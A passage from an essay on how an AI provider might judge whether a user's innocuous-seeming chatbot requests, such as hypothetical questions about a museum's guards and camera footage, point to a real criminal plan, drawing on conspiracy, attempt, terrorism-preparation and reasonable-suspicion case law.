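But the fantasy chats had the same features. In one of them, Valle and his correspondent agreed to kidnap a woman on January 27, 2012, for $4,000 and settled on a place to deliver her. Valle said he had kept a log of her trips to the gym. One July evening he talked to an alleged conspirator about kidnapping another woman, and an hour later he talked about kidnapping her to someone whose chats the prosecution counted as fantasy. The supposedly real plans also required him to kidnap one woman in Manhattan, kidnap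 another in Ohio, and lure his wife to India or Pakistan, all on the same day in February. He wrote about a human-sized oven and a remote cabin, but he had neither and never tried to get them.

Valle had searched the internet for how to kidnap someone, make chloroform and tie someone up, and had read about past kidnappings. The majority accepted that searches can be relevant to intent, but reasoned that Valle's showed an interest in violence against women, and that most people with criminal fantasies probably never act on them.

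Two days after supposedly agreeing to kidnap a former colleague of his wife's, Valle was on the woman's street. He told investigators he had been dropping his wife off to have lunch with her, but both women said there was no lunch. The majority thought a false excuse could not support a conviction when the other evidence was weak, and nobody had shown that he watched the woman or her building.

The strongest part of the case concerned a college friend in Maryland. On July 9, 2012, Valle suggested her as a victim to "Moody Blues", a man in England later identified as Dale Bolinger. The next day he sent Bolinger a "blueprint" with her photograph, a target date of September 2 and a list of supplies. On July 20 he searched for how to kidnap someone and how to use chloroform on a girl. On July 21 he drove to Maryland and texted the friend that he had passed her office. He had lunch with her on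 July 22, and that evening he told Bolinger she had looked "absolutely mouthwatering".

The majority reviewed the same events and concluded that the visit was ordinary and separate from the fantasy. Valle and his wife usually tried to see the friend when they were in Maryland, and his wife and daughter came to the lunch. The blueprint gave a false surname, date of birth and education for the friend. Bolinger twice asked for her address, and Valle put him off both times, though he had asked her for it in January. He never bought the supplies. The two men did not speak for a month after the lunch, and neither mentioned September 2 when the date came. Gardephe had found such silences decisive, because real kidnappers would have wanted to know what went wrong.

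The majority did not say there was no evidence against Valle. It said that a jury must have a reasonable doubt when the evidence supports guilt and innocence about equally. The prosecution also had to prove that somebody else truly agreed with him, and its only evidence of what Bolinger intended was what Bolinger had typed. (The court reversed a second conviction too, for looking up a woman in a police database without an official reason, because the computer crime statute did not clearly cover it.)

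Judge Straub dissented. He thought the jury was entitled to take the two men at their word, and that the majority should have weighed the evidence together instead of dismissing it piece by piece. In his view, one agreement about one woman was enough to convict. Bolinger had asked whether Valle would really go through with it, and Valle had said yes and later called it an "absolute truth". They had discussed the lunch beforehand as a way to confirm their choice of victim. Valle might have hidden the address because he did not yet trust Bolinger. After his arrest, he said Bolinger was "more serious" than the others.

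Straub also accused the majority of circular reasoning. The majority had decided from the chats that Valle was fantasising, then dismissed the searches because they occurred "in a context of deep fantasy". But the jury could have used the searches to decide whether he was fantasising. This is the reverse of the museum problem, since someone who has already settled on an innocent explanation can fit the evidence to it as easily as someone who has settled on a guilty one.

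He was right about that step, but the majority had a better argument that was not circular. The prosecution had conceded that 21 sets of chats were fantasy, so those chats served as a comparison group. If they also contain names, dates, prices and claims of surveillance, such details cannot distinguish a plan from a fantasy. The comparison is weaker for the trip to Maryland, since none of the other chats led to a similar meeting. For that trip, the majority relied on a more limited comparison with Valle's earlier visits to the same friend.

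### Ek's proposal for a stronger overt act

Ek wrote after Gardephe overturned the verdict but before the appeal. She argues that cases like Valle's expose a weakness in conspiracy law. Because an agreement consists of words, a prosecutor can present a fantasy to the jury as if it were direct evidence of the crime. If lunch with a friend then counts as the overt act, nothing shows that the words were serious, and a disgusted jury may convict a man for what he imagines.

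Ek points out that inferring a future crime from a fantasy requires assuming that the person wants the thing to happen and that he will act on the wish. Both assumptions are often wrong. In one study she cites, 95% of participants had had deviant sexual fantasies, and 38% of those had acted on them, a minority but not a negligible one. Among the tens of thousands of members of cannibalism forums, she found one recorded case of someone who had gone on to commit cannibalism.

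Like the NACDL, Ek would require an overt act in every conspiracy case and make the test stricter. Under her test, the act itself must make a criminal purpose more likely, so an act that fits innocence as well as it fits guilt would not count. Handing out police union cards and having lunch with friends would fail. Ek contrasts Valle with a man near Boston who had described online how he planned to kidnap and kill children. When police searched his home, they found a soundproofed basement, torture devices and a child-sized coffin.

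The best reply to her rule is that proof of a plan can come from evidence other than the act. If police have recorded two people seriously agreeing to rob a bank on Friday, the ski mask they buy on Wednesday need not look sinister, and waiting for an act that does could mean waiting until Friday. The Supreme Court had a similar reason in *Cramer* for not requiring the act alone to reveal a traitor's intention. Valle was also acquitted under existing law, because the prosecution had not proved agreement or intent.

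Ek could answer that under existing law he spent 20 months in detention before a judge took the rare step of overturning the jury's verdict. That is a serious objection to how the law works in practice, but it supports requiring better evidence of intent somewhere in the case, not necessarily in the overt act. A provider should likewise look for better evidence outside the preparatory requests. If it counted only suspicious-looking requests, it would miss a careful burglar who keeps every request innocuous and catch a novelist who asks bluntly.

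### What could count as independent evidence

A plain statement of intention is the strongest evidence a provider is likely to find in its own records. It can be independent of the preparatory requests even in the same conversation, provided that a reader could understand it without them. But people also write first-person villains, quote lyrics, make jokes and threaten violence they don't intend. A user's claim to be serious does not help much, since Valle claimed that too. It is more useful to check whether the statement fits the practical facts the user mentions elsewhere, and whether there are signs of a story, such as a character's name or a request to improve the dialogue.

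Named targets and dates make a plan concrete, but they are not in themselves evidence of hostility. In Valle's case, they appeared in the chats that everyone accepted were fantasy. They are also normal in legitimate work. A security consultant will name the museum and may have a date for the inspection, and a novelist may choose a real museum so that the floor plan is right. If there is other evidence of hostility, a target or date makes the threat more urgent.

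Grievances are even weaker evidence. A user who hates a former employer or owes money has a possible motive, but so do many people who will never act on it. Ek gives the example of an employee who daydreams about the office burning down. People also use chatbots to complain, so a provider will see far more grievances than plans. The reviewer should give a grievance weight only if it concerns the same target as the requests. Even then, it is more useful for explaining why a user might have a plan than for proving that the plan exists.

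Some users repeatedly reword a request after the model refuses it. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists "repeated refusal-bypass attempts" among the signs of misuse. But innocent users reword too, especially when the model has misunderstood them. A nurse who is refused an answer about a fatal dose will probably explain her job and ask again. The refusal may also have been the model's mistake, in which case the user's persistence is evidence only of that mistake. How the request changes matters more than how many times the user tries. If a user first asks how to get into a museum without the guards noticing, and after a refusal asks only how quickly guards respond, the first question suggests a plan and the second looks like an attempt to hide it.

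A false account of who is asking can also be evidence of a plan. Suppose the user claims to be the museum's security consultant in one conversation and a student who has never visited it in another. At least one claim is probably false, unless two people share the account, but a provider can rarely check. People also lie to chatbots for innocent reasons, such as to be taken seriously, avoid embarrassment, keep their employer's name out of it or try out a character. The judges in Valle's case disagreed about what his lies meant. The majority took his false details about the Maryland friend as a sign of fantasy, while Straub took them as a sign of caution between real conspirators. A lie gives the reviewer a reason to disbelieve the user's innocent explanation, but it doesn't by itself show that the user was planning misuse.

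Information from outside the service can be the most independent evidence. The museum might report that someone has been photographing its locks, or the police might send a lawful request about a named suspect. Neither would come from the user's own account. The reviewer still has to ask where the information came from, because an angry former partner may invent a report and a worried relative may have seen only the same chats. In Valle's case, his wife's report alerted the authorities to the chats but did not give them a second source for what he intended. Similarly, a relative's screenshot of the museum questions would give the provider no evidence beyond the questions it already has.

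### Chat logs as evidence at trial

Prosecutors have begun to use chatbot conversations much as they use search histories. CNN journalist Eric Levenson describes several cases in *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations*, and Malkin (2026) adds others in *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence*.

In October 2025, federal prosecutors charged Jonathan Rinderknecht with starting a fire that later grew into the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. According to their affidavit, he had asked ChatGPT for a picture of people running from a fire, and told it that he had once burned a Bible and felt "so liberated". They allege that after calling 911 he asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if a cigarette starts a fire, and that he was trying to create an innocent explanation. Rinderknecht pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said the government wanted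 the jury to "read a man's mind through a search bar", and asked the court to exclude some of the logs.

A Florida case from April 2026 is closer to what a provider would see, because some of the questions came before the alleged crime. Prosecutors charged Hisham Abugharbieh with murdering two graduate students. Their affidavit alleges that days before the students disappeared, he asked ChatGPT what happens if a person is put in a black garbage bag and thrown in a dumpster. When ChatGPT replied that this sounded dangerous, he allegedly asked, "How would they find out". It also lists questions about whether he could keep a gun at home without a licence and whether a car's identification number could be changed. Investigators found one student's body in a garbage bag. Abugharbieh had not entered a plea when Levenson wrote.

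Other logs are evidence of different things. Malkin reports that Ja-Zion Robertson, whom a Virginia court sentenced to 25 years for murder, had asked Snapchat's chatbot what would happen if he shot people who came onto his property "with hostile intent". Many homeowners worried about burglars could ask that. In another case she reports, investigators linked Ryan Schaefer to a series of smashed car windows partly through messages to ChatGPT in which he allegedly described smashing them. Those messages would be close to a confession, but they describe damage already done, so they would not have helped anyone foresee it.

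These cases show that people sometimes tell a chatbot highly incriminating things, so a provider that looks for a stated intention can sometimes find one. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the questions in these logs are good predictors of crime.

Investigators start with a fire or a body, find a suspect, and search his records for anything that fits, so they already know which questions matter. The question about the garbage bag seems damning because investigators later found a body in one, and the questions about the gun and the car seem to belong with it. Before the crime, a provider would have seen these questions among those of everyone else who had been watching a crime drama, bought a used car or inherited a shotgun. Malkin puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million, and nobody presents evidence in court of how many of them asked about cigarettes and fires and committed no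 crime.

Juries also see only a selection of the logs. In Valle's trial, the agent had reviewed thousands of messages and the prosecution presented about forty. The defence could respond with some of the others, which helped to defeat the case. To use a trial log as a guide to misuse, a provider would need a similar comparison with other users who asked the same things. Its records show who those users are, but it almost never learns what they went on to do. Hindsight makes the need for this comparison easy to forget after a disaster such as the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, when attention is on the earlier messages.

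### Two versions of the museum questions

In version A, the reviewer has only the five requests. They include a target, since the first question is about a particular museum. But that question is itself one of the requests that need explaining, and the consultant and the novelist would have named a target too. There is no stated intention, false account, refusal for the user to work around or report from outside.

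The reviewer can reasonably suspect a burglary in version A, and might check the rest of the conversation for signs of what the questions are for. If there are none, the reviewer should record that the requests are consistent with a burglary and that there is no independent evidence of one. The reviewer should not write that the user "has researched an escape vehicle", because that phrase assumes the burglary, and the next person to read the file may take it for a finding.

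In version B, the same user also wrote that he will take the silver on the 14th to pay a debt. This sentence gives an intention, a date and a motive, and a reader could understand it without seeing the five questions. But because all three come from one sentence, they are not independent signs of a plan. If a character in a novel is speaking, none of them is evidence of what the user intends to do.

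The sentence could also be innocent, because the silver might be his. Families lend things to small museums, and someone short of money might collect a tea service on the 14th and sell it. He would then have good reason to ask what dealers want to know about ownership, and perhaps to hire a van, but much less reason to ask how long the museum keeps its camera footage or how fast the guards respond to an alarm.

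Here the reviewer may use the requests and the statement to interpret each other, for the reason Stevens gave in *Bourjaily*. The statement rules out the consultant, who would have no reason to take the silver, and the questions about footage and guards make the owner unlikely, but the user could still be a novelist. If the surrounding messages include a chapter outline or a narrator with another name, version B is no stronger evidence of a plan than version A. If they mention the user's real overdraft and include a complaint about his own creditors, the reviewer has independent evidence of a plan to steal the silver, though it is not yet clear that all five questions were part of it.

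## Deciding whether an innocent-looking request counts towards the plan

Even if the reviewer correctly concludes from version B that the user plans to steal the museum's silver on the 14th, the reviewer still doesn't know what each of the five questions was for. A man planning a burglary may also be moving house. If he is deep in debt, he may well have to leave his flat and have no credit card for hiring the van.

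Courts use several tests to connect an act to a crime. Conspiracy law requires only that someone did the act to further the plan. Attempt law requires more. Depending on the country and period, the act must be a substantial step, reveal its own purpose, or be more than merely preparatory. The conspiracy test is closer to what a reviewer mainly needs to know, which is whether a request belongs to the plan. The attempt tests help the reviewer judge how far the plan has progressed.

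### Acts done to further the plan

An act done "to effect the object of the conspiracy", as the federal statute puts it, doesn't have to succeed. If two people had agreed to rob a museum and one of them asked a model how fast the guards respond, the question could be an overt act even if the model refused to answer.

As *Yates* showed, almost any act can meet this test once there is a plan. An act's significance depends on why the person did it, but the test's weakness is that it includes no method for finding out. A reviewer who already believes a burglary was planned may count the van towards the plan simply because vans are useful to burglars. It is safer to ask whether the user would probably have made each request without the plan.

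### The substantial step

The Model Penal Code is a set of model criminal laws that the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, drafted for legislatures to adopt. Under section 5.01, a person who intends a crime is guilty of attempting it once he takes a substantial step in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime. The step must be "strongly corroborative of the actor's criminal purpose". The section gives seven examples of conduct that can qualify:

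- lying in wait for the intended victim, or searching for or following them;
- enticing the victim to the place where the crime is to happen;
- reconnoitring that place;
- unlawfully entering a building, vehicle or enclosure where the crime is to happen;
- possessing materials for the crime that are specially designed for it, or that have no lawful purpose for this person in the circumstances;
- possessing, collecting or making materials at or near the scene, again with no lawful purpose in the circumstances;
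- asking an innocent person to do part of the crime.

Nothing on the list is automatically a substantial step. If the conduct strongly corroborates the purpose, a judge cannot dismiss it as insufficient as a matter of law, but someone still has to decide whether it was in fact a substantial step.

Judge Bryan (1977), in *United States v. Jackson*, applied the list to a planned bank robbery in Brooklyn that did not take place. Vanessa Hodges had recruited Martin Allen to rob the bank as the manager opened it on Monday, June 14, 1976. Robert Jackson drove them there with a suitcase holding a sawed-off shotgun, materials for masks and handcuffs, but they arrived too late to go in with the manager. They decided they needed another man and found William Scott in Coney Island. Back at the bank, Allen went in to find the surveillance camera while Jackson covered the car's number plate with a false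 cardboard one. By then there were customers inside, so the group put the robbery off for a week and went to buy stockings and gloves.

Police arrested Hodges that Friday over another robbery, and she told the FBI everything. On June 21, agents watched the three men drive past the bank, park beside it and circle back. One of the men stood on the corner outside, drinking coffee and looking around. The agents arrested all three and found two loaded shotguns in the car.

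The men conceded that they had conspired but denied any attempt. The trial judge thought the evidence of conspiracy "overwhelming" but called the attempt question "a close one". The appeals court upheld the attempt convictions for both Mondays. On each day the men had scouted the bank and carried equipment that had no lawful use in the circumstances, and either act could have been enough if it strongly corroborated their purpose. Postponing the robbery did not help them, because they had used the delay to prepare further.

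Drinking coffee on a street corner is innocent on its own, but here it looked like reconnaissance because Hodges had already told the agents about the plan, the car and the men.

The Code's drafters wanted courts to focus on what a person had already done rather than what remained to be done, and they expected this to make more people liable for attempt. Even so, talk alone is generally not enough. In a case from Indiana, a 35-year-old man in a chat room asked a government agent posing as a 14-year-old girl to have sex with him. He discussed travelling to meet her in a couple of weeks, but they arranged nothing. A jury convicted him of attempting to entice a minor, and the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, ordered an acquittal on that charge.

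In *United States v. Gladish* (2008), Judge Posner wrote that the law does not punish people just for saying they intend to commit a crime, because "most such talk doesn't lead to action". The defendant might have wanted only the conversation, or have thought that he and the person he was chatting with were both acting out a fantasy. He could have taken a substantial step by agreeing on a time and place, booking a hotel, or buying a gift or a bus ticket, especially a non-refundable one. The Seventh Circuit later repeated in *United States v. Zawada* that a conviction needs measures more concrete than chat-room talk.

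However, words can sometimes count as the step. Posner distinguished an earlier case, *United States v. Goetzke*, in which a man wrote letters to a boy he already knew, flattering him and promising him a motorcycle if he came back to Montana. The man was using the letters to lure the boy, so writing them was part of carrying out the crime.

A question to a chatbot falls somewhere between a boast and a lure. Unlike the boast, it can get the user something useful. But learning how long museums keep camera footage commits him to very little, and he can close the window and do nothing more. Telling an AI agent to book a van for the night of the 14th, however, would resemble buying the bus ticket.

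The test's main weakness is its vagueness. A Marquette Law School (2008) commentary called it "a rather vague standard" that courts have struggled to apply. A judge can find it hard to decide whether men with loaded shotguns outside a bank have taken a substantial step, so the test is unlikely to settle many cases about typed questions.

### The unequivocal act

The New Zealand judge John Salmond proposed that the act itself must show what it was for, a test that would have made the reviewer's task much simpler. He set out the test in a textbook in 1902 and adopted it in *R v Barker* in 1924.

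According to the New Zealand Herald (1924), Arthur Barker wrote to a boy and went to meet him. The boy's father had seen the letter, and a detective and a policeman stopped Barker at the meeting. He admitted intending to commit an offence, but his lawyer argued that intention alone was not a crime. *Proximity in Criminal Attempts*, a law review note on a later New Zealand case, quotes Salmond's judgment, which required overt acts that "declare and proclaim the guilty purpose" without help from other evidence. Under this test, a confession could not turn an act that was innocent on its face into an attempt.

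This usefully stops people from counting an ambiguous act as guilty merely because they already believe the person is guilty. Ek's stricter overt act requirement for conspiracy is a milder version of the same idea.

But the rule produced results that were hard to defend. In *R v Moore*, an elderly man invited a child into his hut, and there was conclusive evidence that he meant to commit a crime. The court found no attempt, because a person might give such an invitation innocently. In *Campbell and Bradley v Ward*, a man climbed into someone else's car and admitted that he meant to steal the battery. This was not attempted theft either, because people can get into cars for innocent reasons.

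The courts then made the test more confusing. Salmond had meant it to show whether an act was close enough to the crime. In *R v Yelds*, four years after *Barker*, the New Zealand Court of Appeal added that the accused must have "started out" to commit the offence. Judges now had to decide whether the act was unequivocal and then, separately, whether it was close enough. The law review note called this absurd, because the test had no purpose if it didn't settle whether the act was close enough.

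New Zealand's Parliament dropped the test in the Crimes Act 1961. *Criminal attempts* (Briggs, 2018) quotes section 72, under which an act closely enough connected with the offence may be an attempt "whether or not there was any act unequivocally showing the intent". The Model Penal Code also rejected the test but kept part of its purpose by requiring that a substantial step corroborate the intent.

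The test works even less well for requests to a model than it did for cars and huts, because a request consists of words. "How do I get the silver out without the guards seeing me?" sounds unequivocal, but the same question could appear in a novel. A reviewer who insisted on unequivocal requests would have to ignore all five museum questions, even after the user had described the burglary in detail.

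### More than merely preparatory

In England and Wales, section 1 of the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* makes a person guilty of an attempt if he intends to commit an offence and does an act "which is more than merely preparatory" to it. The Act does not define the phrase, so its meaning comes from case law.

One of the first cases concerned a greyhound race at Romford in 1985. A man who had bet on the race climbed onto the track during the final bend and waved his arms at the dogs. He hoped the stewards would declare "no race", which would oblige the bookmakers to return his stake, but they didn't think it necessary. In *Regina v Gulliver (orse Gullefer / Gullerfer)*, usually called *Gullefer*, Lord Lane wrote that an attempt starts when preparation ends and the defendant "embarks on the crime proper". Waving at the dogs was still preparation for the theft because more steps had to follow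 before the man could get his money back (Monaghan, 2022, *Criminal Law Directions*).

In *R v Geddes* (1996), the defendant had been in a school toilet block with materials he could have used to restrain a child. The Court of Appeal had little doubt about what he intended, but held that he had not attempted false imprisonment because he had never had any contact with a pupil. *Inchoate offences*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, draws from the case a distinction between actually trying to commit a crime and only getting ready, getting into position or getting equipped.

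Even when someone admits to a plan, a more advanced act is still needed. In the 1991 case *Regina v Campbell (Tony)*, a man admitted he meant to rob a post office. He had ridden there on a motorcycle, got off and walked towards the door. The Court of Appeal allowed his appeal because he had not gone inside, reached the counter or threatened anyone.

The results are uneven. Monaghan contrasts these cases with *R v Tosti* (1997), where examining the padlock on a barn door was enough for attempted burglary. In *R v Toothill* (1998), which Briggs discusses, a man with a knife and a glove nearby had gone far enough when he knocked on the door of an isolated house. The only apparent difference between touching a padlock and walking up to a post office with a plan to rob it, which was not enough for an attempt, is that the burglars had reached something they would have to break.

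By this standard, nearly everything a burglar asks a chatbot is preparation. A request can go beyond preparation when the user can commit the crime through the model itself. When an AI agent sends a deceptive email to a company's staff, as in the example from Pramod and colleagues, the user may have moved from researching the fraud to committing it in the same conversation.

### Reading an act in the light of a known plan

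In *Geddes* and *Campbell*, a known intention did not turn an early act into an attempt. New Zealand courts have disagreed about how much the intention should affect their view of the act.

In *R v Wilcox* (1982), several men had bought balaclavas and air rifles to rob a post office, and police stopped their car a mile from it. Justice Woodhouse accepted that they planned the robbery but held that they were still getting into position. Separate acts of preparation, such as buying the balaclavas and buying the rifles, could not "take on a different quality simply by adding them together".

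The Court of Appeal rejected that approach in *R v Harpur* (2010). Harpur had sent a woman explicit messages about abusing children and was waiting where they had agreed to meet, expecting her to bring two young relatives. The children did not exist, and police had arranged the meeting. The trial judge thought Harpur had not got beyond preparation. The Court of Appeal disagreed, saying that judges should consider his conduct as a whole and that strong evidence of intent could help them assess what his acts meant.

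The New Zealand Supreme Court took a similar view in *Johnston v R* (2016). A father had found Johnston in his back garden one evening, wearing dark clothes and carrying a torch, a few metres from the outbuilding where his 16-year-old daughter slept. Johnston said he had come to burgle the house. The court reasoned that nobody could tell how far he had got without knowing what he was trying to do. Knowing his plan showed which crime his movement towards the outbuilding was a step in, but it did not turn preparation into an attempt.

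That seems right, and a reviewer can reason the same way, since the question about guards is more significant once the reviewer knows about the silver. Woodhouse's warning is also sound if it concerns how close the acts came to the crime, because five questions asked at home do not add up to one act at the museum. But reading the questions together can still make the purpose of each one clearer.

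But *Johnston* also shows the danger that a very clear allegation can make an act look advanced even when the evidence for the allegation is indirect. The prosecution had no message or confession showing that the defendant intended a sexual offence. It relied on old convictions and on what a fellow prisoner and a flatmate said he had told them about teenage girls. The Court of Appeal had distinguished the clarity of the alleged intention from the strength of the evidence for it, and held that clarity let a less advanced act qualify. Briggs warns that with strong enough evidence of intention, a persuasive advocate could make almost any conduct appear guilty. A reviewer should be no more confident that a request furthers a plan than that the plan exists.

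### Laws that punish preparation itself

Attempt law usually leaves preparation unpunished because people change their minds. Jacobs (2011), in *Crossing the Line into Crime*, adds that the law should treat citizens as able to choose not to offend, and should not label someone a criminal for a plan he might have dropped. Legislators have made exceptions, especially for terrorism, and these differ in what prosecutors must prove.

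Section 5 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2006 depends almost entirely on intention. It applies to a person who intends to commit acts of terrorism, or to help someone else commit them, and engages in "any conduct in preparation for giving effect to his intention". The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The conduct requirement is close to the overt act test in conspiracy, but the offence doesn't require a second person. If the user planned to bomb the museum for a political cause, a question about its closing routine could be enough if the prosecution proved his intention.

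Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or record information likely to be useful to a terrorist or, since a 2019 amendment, to view it online. Prosecutors need not prove that the person planned an attack. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and the Act now lists journalism and academic research as examples. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, read the section as excluding everyday information that a terrorist might also use. On that reading, the section could cover a bomb-making manual but not a museum's closing time.

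An AI provider could similarly treat a few kinds of information as dangerous no matter who asks, but for ordinary information it would have to rely on evidence of the user's purpose. If it treated every question about vans or alarm systems as dangerous, it would flag a very large number of people who had done nothing wrong.

France created an offence of individual terrorist preparation in 2014. To commit it, a person must intentionally prepare a serious attack as part of an individual plan to spread intimidation or terror. He must also have possessed, obtained or made objects or substances that could endanger others, and have done at least one other thing on a statutory list, such as gathering information about a target or training with weapons. Research about a building is therefore not enough without a dangerous object or substance.

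The original law also covered "searching for" dangerous objects. France's Constitutional Council struck those words out in April 2017 (decision 2017-625 QPC). Parliament had not said what acts would amount to searching, so the offence could reach conduct that did not itself show a will to prepare an attack. A typed question might have counted as searching.

The Council also held that the preparatory facts could not by themselves prove the intention. Prosecutors have to prove it in some other way, and the facts then corroborate it. This law is the closest of these to the rule that a reviewer needs independent evidence of purpose before counting preparatory requests.

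These terrorism offences do not cover every planned massacre. In UK law, terrorism involves a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, so section 5 does not apply to someone who plans alone to kill many people out of a fascination with violence. Conspiracy law does not apply either, because he is acting alone, and he may not commit the offence of attempt until shortly before the attack. After a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024, Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, recommended a new offence of preparing a mass killing that would not require a terrorist motive. The government said in 2025 that it would legislate to close the gap.

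A general offence of preparation would go much further. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, suggested one in 2007 and, as Briggs recounts, later abandoned the idea. According to the project page for *Conspiracy and Attempts*, the government accepted the Commission's final recommendations but will not implement them. Briggs sees some merit in a separate offence with a lower penalty, because it would avoid calling early preparation an attempt. But she acknowledges that courts would then have to decide where preparation begins, and might keep moving that point earlier.

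### The museum questions under the four tests

The table applies the four tests to the museum questions, first by themselves (version A) and then with good evidence of the planned theft (version B). Since the user seems to be acting alone, the conspiracy test serves here only to decide whether a request is part of his plan. "No" under version A means that the evidence does not satisfy the test, not that the user is innocent.

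| Request | Done to further the plan | Substantial step | Unequivocal act | More than merely preparatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The museum's likely closing routine | A: no; B: yes | A: no; B: arguable | A: no; B: no | A: no; B: no |
| How long such places keep camera footage | A: no; B: probably | A: no; B: no | A: no; B: no | A: no; B: no |
| Hiring a van without a credit card | A: no; B: unclear | A: no; B: no | A: no; B: no | A: no; B: no |
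| What silver dealers ask about ownership | A: no; B: probably | A: no; B: no | A: no; B: no | A: no; B: no |
| How fast private guards respond to an alarm | A: no; B: probably | A: no; B: no | A: no; B: no | A: no; B: no |

Knowing the plan affects the conspiracy test most. The unequivocal act test has the same result in both versions because it excludes outside evidence of purpose. The English test does too, because the user has done nothing at the museum. New Zealand's approach in *Harpur* and *Johnston* might help a prosecutor in a borderline case, but not in this one, where the user typed questions weeks before the burglary.

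Asking about the closing routine is arguably a substantial step, because reconnoitring the place is on the Model Penal Code's list. But asking a model what the routine is likely to be is weak reconnaissance, since this user received an educated guess, whereas Allen walked into the bank and found the camera. The five questions together are not much closer to a substantial step. In a robbery appeal, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, quoted an earlier ruling that scouting a target and collecting the tools can together be a substantial step. As far as the reviewer knows, the user hasn't visited the museum or collected anything.

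A request can therefore belong to a criminal plan and still be mere preparation. The reviewer should record both points, for example by writing "He asked about the closing routine, apparently as part of a plan to steal the silver, but there is no sign that he has visited the museum or hired a van." This is much more accurate than "He has begun a burglary."

### What makes a request count

The conspiracy test gives no method for telling which requests further a plan, so the reviewer needs to look at the details of each request. These details matter only once there is independent evidence of the plan.

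**A question is stronger evidence when it is specific to the target.** Only the first question concerns this museum. The second is about "places like that", and the other three would apply to almost any building or antique. A question about which of the museum's doors the last member of staff locks would be much more closely connected to the plan. General questions can still count, since a burglar may know little about alarms, but they need more support from the rest of the record.

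**Fit with the plan and the other requests.** A request fits well if it solves a problem the plan has. The robbers in *Jackson* went to Coney Island to look for another man because they needed help, which made the trip part of the robbery. Someone stealing silver to pay a debt has to sell it, and a dealer may ask where it came from, so the fourth question fits. The van request fits less well, because a tea service would go in a rucksack and the user's debts, which give him a motive for burglary, also give him a reason to move somewhere cheaper. If the record shows that he is about to take thirty paintings as well, the van request fits much better.

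An owner selling his own silver might also ask the fourth question, so the reviewer should compare how well it fits the plan with how well it fits the best innocent explanation.

**Timing.** An act can further a plan only if the plan already exists. If the user asked about cameras three weeks ago and first thought of stealing the silver yesterday, his question was not a step in the burglary, even if the answer gave him the idea. People often plan before they write anything down, so questions asked before the user states his plan may still be part of it, though the reviewer will be less sure. A question asked after he states the plan is easier to connect to it, especially if it mentions the night of the 14th.

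Timing can also show that someone still intends to carry out a plan after a setback. In *Jackson*, the men bought gloves and stockings after postponing the robbery, and returned a week later even though they knew the police had arrested Hodges. If the user writes on the 15th that the museum was too busy and asks when it next closes early, the new question suggests that he has delayed the burglary rather than abandoned it.

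**Rarity among ordinary users.** A request that few people make is usually stronger evidence of a plan than a common one. For example, far more people ask about hiring a van than about how quickly guards respond to an alarm. But the comparison should be with people in the user's apparent situation, since security consultants often ask about guards. The Model Penal Code includes a similar test of whether materials have a lawful purpose for the actor in the circumstances. Lock picks may therefore be much stronger evidence against someone with no connection to locksmithing than against a locksmith.

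**Concealment.** Covering the car's number plate was strong evidence in *Jackson* because an honest driver outside a bank has no need to do it. A request to avoid detection can be similarly revealing if the user wants to hide the crime, such as when he asks how to stop a museum's cameras from recording his face. Asking how long the museum keeps its footage is more ambiguous. A burglar might want to know when the recording of his earlier visit will be deleted, but someone whose bag went missing in the gallery would want to know how soon to ask for the recording.

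Ordinary privacy should not count as concealment. People use cash, private browsers and second email addresses for many reasons, and some have no credit card. In version B, the reviewer has good grounds to count the closing routine and reasonable grounds to count the footage, the dealers and the guards. The reviewer should not count the van until something connects it to the silver, such as a booking for the 14th or a question about parking behind the museum.

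## Weighing the whole pattern

After going through the museum questions one at a time, a reviewer still has to judge how likely a burglary is from all the evidence together. Conspiracy and attempt trials offer little help, because jurors return a verdict without explaining how they weighed the evidence. The law of police suspicion is more useful, because since 1968 American judges have had to decide, and explain, when a series of innocent acts entitles an officer to step in.

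### Innocent acts and police suspicion

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), two men took turns walking the same stretch of street, stared into the same shop window about 24 times, and conferred on the corner after each trip. A third man joined them briefly and left, and they later followed him. Officer McFadden, who had spent 30 years watching for shoplifters in that neighbourhood, suspected a robbery. He patted down Terry's clothing and found a gun.

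The Court upheld the search. Chief Justice Warren wrote that shop windows "are made to be looked in", but that these acts, each perhaps innocent in itself, had together "warranted further investigation". Under this standard, called reasonable suspicion, an officer must point to specific facts and not just a hunch. It is lower than probable cause, the standard for an arrest, and much lower than showing that a crime is more likely than not.

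Twelve years later, in *Reid v. Georgia* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court showed that a list of suspicious facts can also be too weak to justify a stop. A man named Reid flew from Fort Lauderdale to Atlanta early one morning with only a shoulder bag, and occasionally looked back at another passenger with a similar bag. A federal agent thought he fitted the "drug courier profile", an informal list of traits that agents associated with smugglers. Reid's bag did contain cocaine, but the Court held that the agent had no reasonable suspicion, because most of the facts described "a very large category of presumably innocent travelers". If so little could justify a stop, the police could stop people almost at random.

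The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *United States v. Sokolow* (1989). Andrew Sokolow paid $2,100 for two plane tickets from a roll of $20 bills, flew from Honolulu to Miami in July, and stayed 48 hours. He seemed nervous, checked no luggage, and gave a telephone number listed under another name. Agents stopped him on his return and eventually found about a kilogram of cocaine. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that each fact was "quite consistent with innocent travel" but that together they amounted to reasonable suspicion.

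The Ninth Circuit had required at least one fact that pointed to ongoing crime, such as an alias. Habits that smugglers share with other people, such as paying cash, would count only alongside such a fact, and only if the government had data showing that the combination did not fit "significant numbers of innocent persons". Seven justices rejected this test as too rigid. Rehnquist pointed out that an alias can be innocent, since a traveller may want to hide a trip to a hospital, and that a large roll of $20 bills is unusual even if it is lawful.

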